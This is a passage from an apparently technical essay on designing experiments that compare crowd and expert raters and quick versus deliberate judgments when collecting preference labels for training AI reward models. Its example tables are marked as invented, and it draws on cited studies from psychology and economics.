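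Jha also puts the chance that any model would move at 28%, which can't be right if one particular pair had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha got the 28% in two ways, by resampling the items and by using a formula that assumes the six models are evenly spaced. They weren't, and putting their actual gaps into the formula gives roughly 60%. Jha uses the match between the two methods to support estimates for larger rankings, such as an 86% chance of at least one change among ten models. Those estimates are therefore uncertain, but models do swap more easily when a ranking has more of them in the same range, because they are closer together.

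Rankings can be stable even when individual judgments aren't. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by language models and agreed on overall quality in only 56.8% of comparisons. But repeatedly dropping half of the experts hardly changed the ranking of the models, with an average correlation of 0.98 between the old and new orders. A ranking averages thousands of labels for each model, so differences in opposite directions cancel out.

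A reward model uses the same labels differently, learning which features distinguish the winning answer in each pair. Suppose model X writes the longer answer in half of its comparisons with model Y and the shorter one in the other half. Crowd raters pick the longer answer 60% of the time and experts pick it 40% of the time. X wins half of its comparisons under either group's labels, so the ranking is the same. But a reward model trained on the crowd's labels would score the longer answer about 0.4 higher on the Bradley-Terry scale, while one trained on the experts' labels would score it about 0.4 lower.

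Jha expects differences between groups to affect reward models but tested only language models acting as judges. Training can average out some of the disagreement, as it did in the experiment by Kern and colleagues, so the risk to a reward model is greatest when the two groups disagree about the same feature on many items.

Reward models can also hide disagreement between raters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on the majority labels in MultiPref. On average, it gave the higher-scoring answer a 79% chance of winning on pairs where raters agreed on a winner, and still 66% on pairs that most raters had called a tie. Its predictions were about as decisive on pairs where raters preferred different answers as on pairs where they agreed.

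### Crossing expertise with working conditions

The experimenter needs four groups to separate the effect of expertise from the effect of working conditions. Half of the crowd raters work under normal conditions and half get more time and pay, and the experts are split the same way. The table gives invented results, where A is the longer answer in each pair.

| | Normal time and pay | More time and pay |
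|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 62% | 50% |
| Experts | 52% | 45% |

A typical re-labelling study compares the top left cell with the bottom right and finds a gap of 17 points, which can be divided in two ways. If the crowd is first given better conditions, A's share falls from 62% to 50%, so conditions account for 12 points and the difference between crowd and experts accounts for the remaining 5. If experts first replace the crowd under normal conditions, the share falls from 62% to 52%. Better conditions then lower it to 45%, so they account for only 7 points.

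Both calculations are correct. They differ because better conditions change the crowd's labels more than the experts', perhaps because experts spot errors quickly even when they hurry. Averaging the two results gives a convenient summary of the whole gap, with 9.5 points attributed to conditions and 7.5 to the difference between the groups. But a developer deciding whether to give its current raters more time and pay should use the 12-point figure, because that is how much the change would affect their labels.

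The 12 and the 7 estimate effects of working conditions because the experimenter can assign those conditions at random. The remaining points still mix knowledge with values, training and everything else that distinguishes people with graduate degrees, since researchers can't assign expertise at random. The "more time and pay" condition also changes both time and pay, so separating their effects requires the design described in the section on pay.

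Recruitment can also bias the comparison, because few experts may accept crowd wages and those who do may be unusual. The experimenter can hire all the experts on the same terms and then give a random half a surprise raise, as Herbst did with typists. If the experts' base rate has to be higher than the crowd's, the experimenter could add a crowd group paid at the experts' rate.

With 20 labels per rater and the same correlation as before, detecting the average 9.5-point effect of conditions takes about 420 labels, from 21 raters, in each of the four groups. Testing whether the crowd's 12-point effect differs from the experts' 7-point effect takes about 6,000 labels, from 300 raters, per group. Most developers could afford the first test but not the second, so they should report the effects for the crowd and the experts separately, with margins of error, and be careful about claiming that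 experts are less sensitive to conditions.

The closest real example comes from moral philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers and to academics in other fields. They tested whether judgments depended less on wording and order after a forced delay in which participants were encouraged to think about different versions of the case. The delay didn't help, and wording and order swayed philosophers as easily as the other academics. This suggests that experts' labels aren't automatically free of the distortions that affect the crowd, though extra time may still help raters find factual errors.

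### Training as another difference

Developers often train experts more thoroughly than they train the crowd, and training can change labels as well as help people express what they already think. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts points, and reaching the destination adds a large number of them. Participants learned the scoring, then watched pairs of short routes and said which route in each pair they preferred.

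The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of ten. One group learned to prefer the route that had earned more points so far. Another learned to prefer the route whose decisions lost less compared with ideal play. The third had no such training. The two rules can conflict, for instance when one route collects coins but leads away from the destination and the other heads straight for it.

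Each trained group's labels fitted the rule it had learned better than the untrained group's labels did. The groups were formed at random, so if training had only revealed opinions that people already held, the two trained groups probably wouldn't have moved towards different rules. Both groups also knew the same scoring system, so training changed how they used it to form a preference rather than what counted as success.

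The effect only partly carried over to a new game. People trained to judge by points so far still followed that rule more than the untrained group did, but people trained to judge by good decisions no longer followed theirs more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the second rule was too tiring to apply after learning another game. In a separate experiment with nine people per group, they changed only the question. Asking which route had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which one people preferred, moved labels slightly towards the points rule, while asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect.

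The groups were small, and each person gave up to 50 labels. The statistical tests seem to treat those labels as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. Comparing routes in a game with a known score also differs greatly from comparing two poems. Still, if a developer trains experts to penalise padding and then finds that they prefer shorter answers than the crowd does, the training could account for the whole difference. The developer should give both groups the same training, or train a random half of each.

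### When experts should replace the crowd

Expert labels are the right benchmark when the question is factual, such as whether an answer gives a safe dose. But if the labels are meant to record a community's tastes or decisions, using experts' labels replaces the crowd's values with those of a smaller, more educated group.

Many disagreements are about taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues classified by hand the causes of disagreement in a set of MultiPref pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair. The amount of detail in the answers contributed to 38% of the disagreements, while factual errors and similar faults contributed to 14%. An expert can settle whether an answer contains an error, but has no special authority on whether someone asking about gold and silver necklaces wants a 53-word answer or a 356-word one.

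Agreement between experts gives a rough idea of where their knowledge is useful. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts.

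How well experts agree can depend on the exact question as well as the topic. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated 200 conversations in which one person supported another. They agreed well on how much practical advice a reply contained (0.77) but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). Kumar and colleagues therefore used the experts' level of agreement as the benchmark for each question instead of treating their labels as correct.

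But high agreement among experts isn't enough to justify replacing the crowd's labels. Doctors might all prefer an answer that lists every side effect of a drug, while most patients prefer one that explains the three they are likely to notice. The doctors' agreement could reflect shared training or professional caution as much as knowledge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) makes the related point that disagreement among experts can reflect real differences in interpretation, so averaging it away loses information.

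A developer can often use experts' knowledge without giving them the final choice. Experts write notes listing the factual errors in each answer, without saying which answer they prefer, and a random half of the crowd reads the notes before choosing. In the example above, the crowd with more time and pay picked the longer answer 50% of the time, and experts under the same conditions picked it 45% of the time. If crowd raters who see the notes pick it 46% of the time, missing knowledge explains about 4 of the 5 points. If they stay at 50%, the gap more likely comes from taste or training, and the developer would need some other reason to prefer the experts' labels. The notes should cover both answers equally thoroughly, because raters may treat a long list of small faults as a hint about which answer they are supposed to reject.

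## Asking the same raters to judge quickly and then with time to think

Asking the same raters to judge a pair of answers quickly and later with time to think avoids the differences between people that affect a comparison of experts with the crowd. The experiment needs comparison groups to measure how often raters change their judgments when conditions stay the same and how much the first judgment influences the second.

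### Two answers to the same problem

Psychologists use this method to study how people reason. Many distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In the standard account, System 1 produces an answer and System 2 sometimes corrects it. Researchers can't confirm this from the final answer alone, because someone who gives the right answer may have had it from the start.

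Bago and De Neys (2016) tested whether deliberation works mainly by correcting intuition. If it does, most people who finish with the right answer should have started with a wrong one. In four experiments, participants had to answer each problem immediately and then had extra time before giving a final answer. Their two answers could both be right, both be wrong, change from wrong to right, or change from right to wrong.

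In *The intuitive greater good* (2019), the same researchers applied the method to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. These are closer to preference labels, because people disagree about the right answer. An influential theory held that people first feel they must refuse and choose the greater good only after overriding that feeling. In four studies, choosing the greater good didn't depend on overriding it, which led Bago and De Neys to revise the theory. According to the lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, this result seems to conflict with another study that also challenges the theory, so it is still unclear what deliberation does to moral judgments.

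The same caution applies to raters' second labels. A rater may think carefully and still give the same label, and a changed label doesn't show that thinking corrected a mistake.

Raters may also not use the extra time. Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues found in *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* that the faster people produced a first answer, the more right it felt. A rater who feels sure of a quick choice has little reason to reread the text, even if the feeling comes only from a confident opening sentence. It would help to ask raters how sure they are after the quick choice, then check whether the confident ones used the extra time.

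Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023), in *Fast then slow*, studied a bias that fades as people revise their choices. When people choose between two options, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them, but not clearly worse than the other, tends to make the first more popular. In their experiments, people's fast first choices showed this effect, and later revisions reduced it to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another. It remained large only when the two main options had the same value. These options had objective values, which answers such as poems do not. But if preference labels behave similarly, extra time will remove a distortion when a rater clearly prefers one answer, but not when the two are nearly tied.

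### Three arms for preference labels

An experimenter can randomly assign raters to three arms. Everyone judges the same pairs twice, a week apart, and only the time allowed differs. "Quick" might mean one minute per pair and "slow" at least four minutes. The results below are invented.

| Arm | Switched from longer to shorter answer | Switched from shorter to longer | All labels changed | Net shift to shorter |
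|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, then slow | 18% | 6% | 24% | 12 points |
| Slow, then slow | 7% | 7% | 14% | 0 points |
| Quick, then quick | 8% | 6% | 14% | 2 points |

We can't attribute all the switches in the first row (24% of labels) to hurrying. The longer answer's share falls by only 12 points, for example from 62% to 50%. The remaining 12% of labels cancel out, with 6% switching in each direction. Raters in the slow-slow arm changed 14% of their labels even though their conditions stayed the same, so instability alone could account for nearly all of these cancelling switches.

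The quick-quick arm shows how steady hurried labels are. The slow-slow arm can't show this, because people may waver more when they hurry. Suppose that random changes are independent and that extra time alters nobody's view. The change rate to expect in the first arm, *c*, then depends on the slow-slow rate, *s*, and the quick-quick rate, *q*:

(1 − 2c)² = (1 − 2s)(1 − 2q)

If *s* and *q* are both 14%, *c* is also 14%, well below the observed 24%. But if hurried raters had changed 31% of their labels, *c* would be about 24%, and all the changes in the first arm could be random. Random changes would split about evenly between the two directions, because slow raters in this example pick each answer half the time. The 18% to 6% split is therefore better evidence of a directional shift than the 24% total.

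The quick-quick arm also measures the effect of seeing a pair again. Preference for the longer answer fell by 2 points there without any extra time, so perhaps 2 of the 12 points in the first arm come from the second look and 10 from the time to think. If a second quick look produced most of the shift, a developer might prefer adding one to making the first look longer.

These are the change rates from the earlier sample-size example, so about 463 repeated labels per arm, with 20 from each rater, would be enough to tell the first two arms apart.

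### What raters carry over from the first judgment

Raters may stick with their first choice, or with the impression behind it, which makes the effect of time look too small. To detect this anchoring, the experimenter needs raters who judge slowly without having judged quickly before, such as those in the first round of the slow-slow arm. Suppose those raters pick the longer answer 50% of the time, while raters in the quick-then-slow arm start at 62% and move only to 55%. The within-rater change is 7 points, but the difference between the two arms' first rounds is 12 points, so anchoring probably accounts for the 5-point gap.

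Comparing only the first rounds avoids carry-over, as it does when conditions vary by session. The repeated judgments also show how unstable the labels are and which ones change. If the two comparisons give different sizes for the shift, the first-round comparison better predicts what would happen if the developer gave new raters more time.

A rater who remembers clicking the left-hand answer may click there again without rereading, so the software should hide the first choice and shuffle the answers' positions each time. As with the repeats that measure the noise floor, every arm needs the same delay and the same work between judgments. A delay of days or weeks makes raters less likely to remember their choices, but some won't return.

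*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) suggests what to expect. Students made hypothetical investment choices, and 275 of them were invited back two to four weeks later. About 86% returned. They made fewer inconsistent choices at the start of the second session than at the start of the first. This was true even of those who now faced different sums of money, so they were probably not repeating remembered choices. Benjamin and colleagues think the students had learned to try harder to be consistent.

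Raters could learn from the first round what mistakes to look for. Raters in the slow-slow and quick-quick arms get the same practice, so the experimenter can subtract its effect. Having raters judge slowly and then quickly would be much less useful, because someone who spent four minutes finding the error in an answer may still remember it when given one minute to judge the same answer.

Raters may also guess what the experimenter wants. If they are timed first and then told to take their time, many will suspect that the experimenter expects them to change their labels. Others will think the experimenter is checking their consistency. All arms should therefore get the same neutral explanation at the start, for instance that some pairs will appear more than once and either answer is acceptable each time. The first round of the slow-slow arm helps again here, because those raters haven't seen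 a contrast between fast and slow work.

### Confronting people with inconsistent choices

Economists have tried a more direct method, in which they show people their own conflicting choices and ask whether they want to change them.

Benjamin and colleagues recruited 596 students at Cornell University and asked how they would invest for retirement. The survey presented the same investments in several ways. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages, and another might combine the stages into a single set of odds. At first, about 26% of choices were inconsistent across such versions.

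The software then put both choices on one screen and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students could change either choice, change both or leave them alone. Roughly half of these screens were placebos, showing two choices that already agreed. Among the 237 students who attended both sessions, the results were:

| What the student saw | How often they revised |
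|---|---|
| Two inconsistent choices | 46.0% |
| Two consistent choices (placebo) | 1.9% |
| A cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A | 72.9% |

The placebo result shows that students didn't change their choices merely because someone asked about them. It doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because only the other screens told students that they had made opposite choices. There is some evidence against strong pressure, though. One rule required students to make the same later choice whether or not they had previously turned down a safe option, and they broke it about as often at the end (14.2%) as at the beginning (13.9%).

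Across all the rules, the share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% by the end of the second session. But the share of students' choices that were the same in both sessions rose only from 68.1% before any reconsideration to 72.2% afterwards. Benjamin and colleagues take this rise as evidence that students were moving towards the same preferences each time. The increase is statistically clear but small, and it suggests that people can remove most of the contradictions within a session and still choose differently a few weeks later.

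Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, first asked 110 people, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that anyone who picks A over B and B over C should also pick A over C. Participants could let a rule determine their choice in a gamble for real money or make the choice themselves. They accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time and deliberately absurd opposites about 10% of the time.

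Participants then chose between gambles and often broke rules they had accepted. The software showed them each conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule or do nothing. In 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule 47% of the time, dropped the rule 13% and left the conflict in place 37%. In 124 conflicts with absurd rules, they changed their choices to fit only 20% of the time and dropped the rule 35%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

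*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) re-analyses the data and narrows that conclusion. It accounts for each person contributing several conflicts and examines the six rules separately. For only two of them did people revise their choices reliably more often for the standard rule than for its opposite. These were the rule about A, B and C, and the rule that someone who picks A from three options should still pick A after one of the others is removed. Some of the null results rest on very little data, since the original experiment recorded only seven conflicts with one of the absurd rules. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online study of 500 people, which tested another of the four remaining rules, also found no difference. Participants changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the standard rule and 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

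Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about three options on 451 people online. Those who had accepted and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the absurd version. In the original laboratory data, the figures were 71% and 17%. Of the online participants, 51% had accepted the absurd rule. People who rate AI answers online may be more like this group than like students in a laboratory, so a developer should expect many raters to leave conflicts unresolved because they haven't understood the question.

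The software could show raters a pair on which their quick and slow labels differ, and offer four replies: the first label was right, the second was right, the answers are equally good, or the rater can't say. It should also include pairs on which the labels agree, as a control. The replies would help separate slips from indifference. In the Cornell experiment, students who kept two conflicting choices gave indifference as the reason 25% of the time, and said the situations really were different 57% of the time.

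Showing raters where their labels conflict can itself influence them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) observes that the existing experiments involve a sort of "education" or "preaching". The safest order is to collect all the quick and slow labels before showing raters any conflicts, so that this can't affect the labels.

### When nobody can judge twice

Sometimes each rater can judge a pair only once, perhaps because the project is too short for a delay. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows what an experimenter can still learn from two randomly assigned groups. It covers influences such as which option is the default, but the reasoning also applies to a deadline if the deadline doesn't change what raters actually prefer.

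Suppose 64% of hurried raters pick answer A, compared with 46% of unhurried ones, and suppose hurrying only ever pushes people towards A. Then the 36% who pick B when hurried would also pick B with time to think, and the 46% who pick A with time to think would also pick A when hurried. The remaining 18% pick A only when hurried.

| Type of rater | Hurried choice | Unhurried choice | Share of raters |
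|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | A | A | 46% |
| Always picks B | B | B | 36% |
| Depends on the deadline | A | B | 18% |

The deadline therefore leaves 82% of raters unaffected, and 56% of those (46/82) prefer A. The experimenter can calculate this without knowing any individual rater's type.

The preferences of the other 18% are unknown. A's share of the whole pool is 46% if none of them truly prefers A, and 64% if all of them do. It is 56% if they resemble the unaffected raters, but they may well differ. For example, people with weak preferences may be easier to influence and may also lean towards B.

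The method is useful to an experimenter who won't assume that either label is right when the hurried and unhurried labels differ. An experimenter who trusts the unhurried labels can take 46% as the answer. The caution matters a good deal in this example, because the unhurried group as a whole favours B while most unaffected raters favour A.

The assumption that hurrying pushes every rater the same way is doubtful for preference labels, because random changes in raters' answers will make some of them pick A only when they aren't hurried. If 6% of raters do so, the same totals imply that 70% give the same answer whether or not they are hurried, 57% of those prefer A, and between 40% and 70% of all raters prefer A. With no limit on the share of raters who pick A only when unhurried, that last range widens to between 10% and 100%. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring such raters biases the estimate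 for the consistent group towards 50%, so the majority in that group is at least as large as it appears.

The method also can't detect a bias that affects quick and slow judgments equally. If raters favour a confident tone whether or not they hurry, the method will count that as a preference.

Goldin and Reck suggest also using time pressure to vary how easily something else sways people. Suppose an experimenter randomises both the deadline and the order of the answers, and the order only ever pushes raters towards the second answer.

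| | A's share when A is first | A's share when A is second | Unaffected by order | Unaffected and prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 40% | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Unhurried | 50% | 60% | 90% | 50% |

Without the deadline, another 20% of raters are no longer swayed by the order. Half of them prefer A, compared with 57% of the raters who resist the order even in a hurry. If the 10% who are still swayed without a deadline also split evenly, A's share of the whole pool is about 55%. The even split among that 10% is a guess, but it is informed by the observed preferences of other raters who are fairly easy to sway. The calculation assumes that the deadline changes only how much the order matters, so it fails if hurried raters also miss errors in the text.

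### Whether slower judgments are more genuine

Slow labels are easiest to defend when hurrying kept raters from seeing something they care about. For example, if a rater picks an answer without reading far enough to see that it gives the wrong dose, the choice doesn't show that they were willing to accept the error.

Benjamin and colleagues also make a more general argument, based on the view of many philosophers that what is good for a person depends on what they would want after full deliberation and without errors in reasoning. No experiment achieves those conditions, but Benjamin and colleagues assume that choices made closer to them deserve more weight. They acknowledge that this might be wrong, because partly improving the conditions can in principle make choices worse. They found no sign of this within a session, where further rounds of reconsideration didn't send students back towards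 their original choices.

De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, objects to assuming that deliberate thinking is correct by definition. So anyone who prefers slow labels needs a reason other than their slowness, such as evidence that raters notice more errors when they have time to think. The objection doesn't imply that intuition is better.

Long deliberation could make some labels worse. A rater who laughed at one goldfish poem might, after four minutes, choose the other because its rhymes are more regular, a reason that is easier to explain. If the poem's purpose is to amuse, the first reaction was the better guide. In the Cornell experiment, 38% of the explanations students gave for revising a choice were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues think the questions helped these students understand their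 preferences. But students might have said the same if the questions had given them new preferences, which could also happen to raters who form their preferences on the spot.

Raters can also use extra time to defend a choice or find a respectable reason for a new one. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study gives some reason to suspect that revised choices may be no more considered than the originals. People who changed their gambles to fit the rule made their first click after 28 seconds on average, compared with 41 seconds for those who kept their gambles and dropped the rule. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their gambles in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%, while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that fast revisions could reflect a strong preference for the rule, but they could also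 mean that some people deferred to it without much thought. A forced delay also didn't help the philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study.

An experimenter can test some of what the claim implies. If slow labels are better informed, raters should catch more planted errors when they judge slowly. If slow labels are more settled, raters in the slow-slow arm should change fewer labels than raters in the quick-quick arm, which didn't happen in the invented example above. Stability is weak evidence by itself, though, because careless habits can be stable too.

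Researchers can also ask raters which of their two labels they stand by, showing both in random order without revealing which one was quick. If raters choose the slow label 80% of the time, they apparently see the quick one as a mistake. If they choose it about half the time, the extra minutes made little difference by their own standards. This test somewhat favours the slow label, because raters again have time to think.

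Chatbot users often read quickly too. Someone who asks for a restaurant suggestion may read two lines and leave, so a rater who also read two lines may predict that person's satisfaction better than one who studied both answers for four minutes. For such requests, the developer might reasonably train on quick labels, or give raters about as much time as users take. But a user who skims medical advice can still be harmed by a wrong dose in the last paragraph. For medical advice, the developer needs raters who read to the end, even if most users would prefer the answer those raters reject when they only glance at both.
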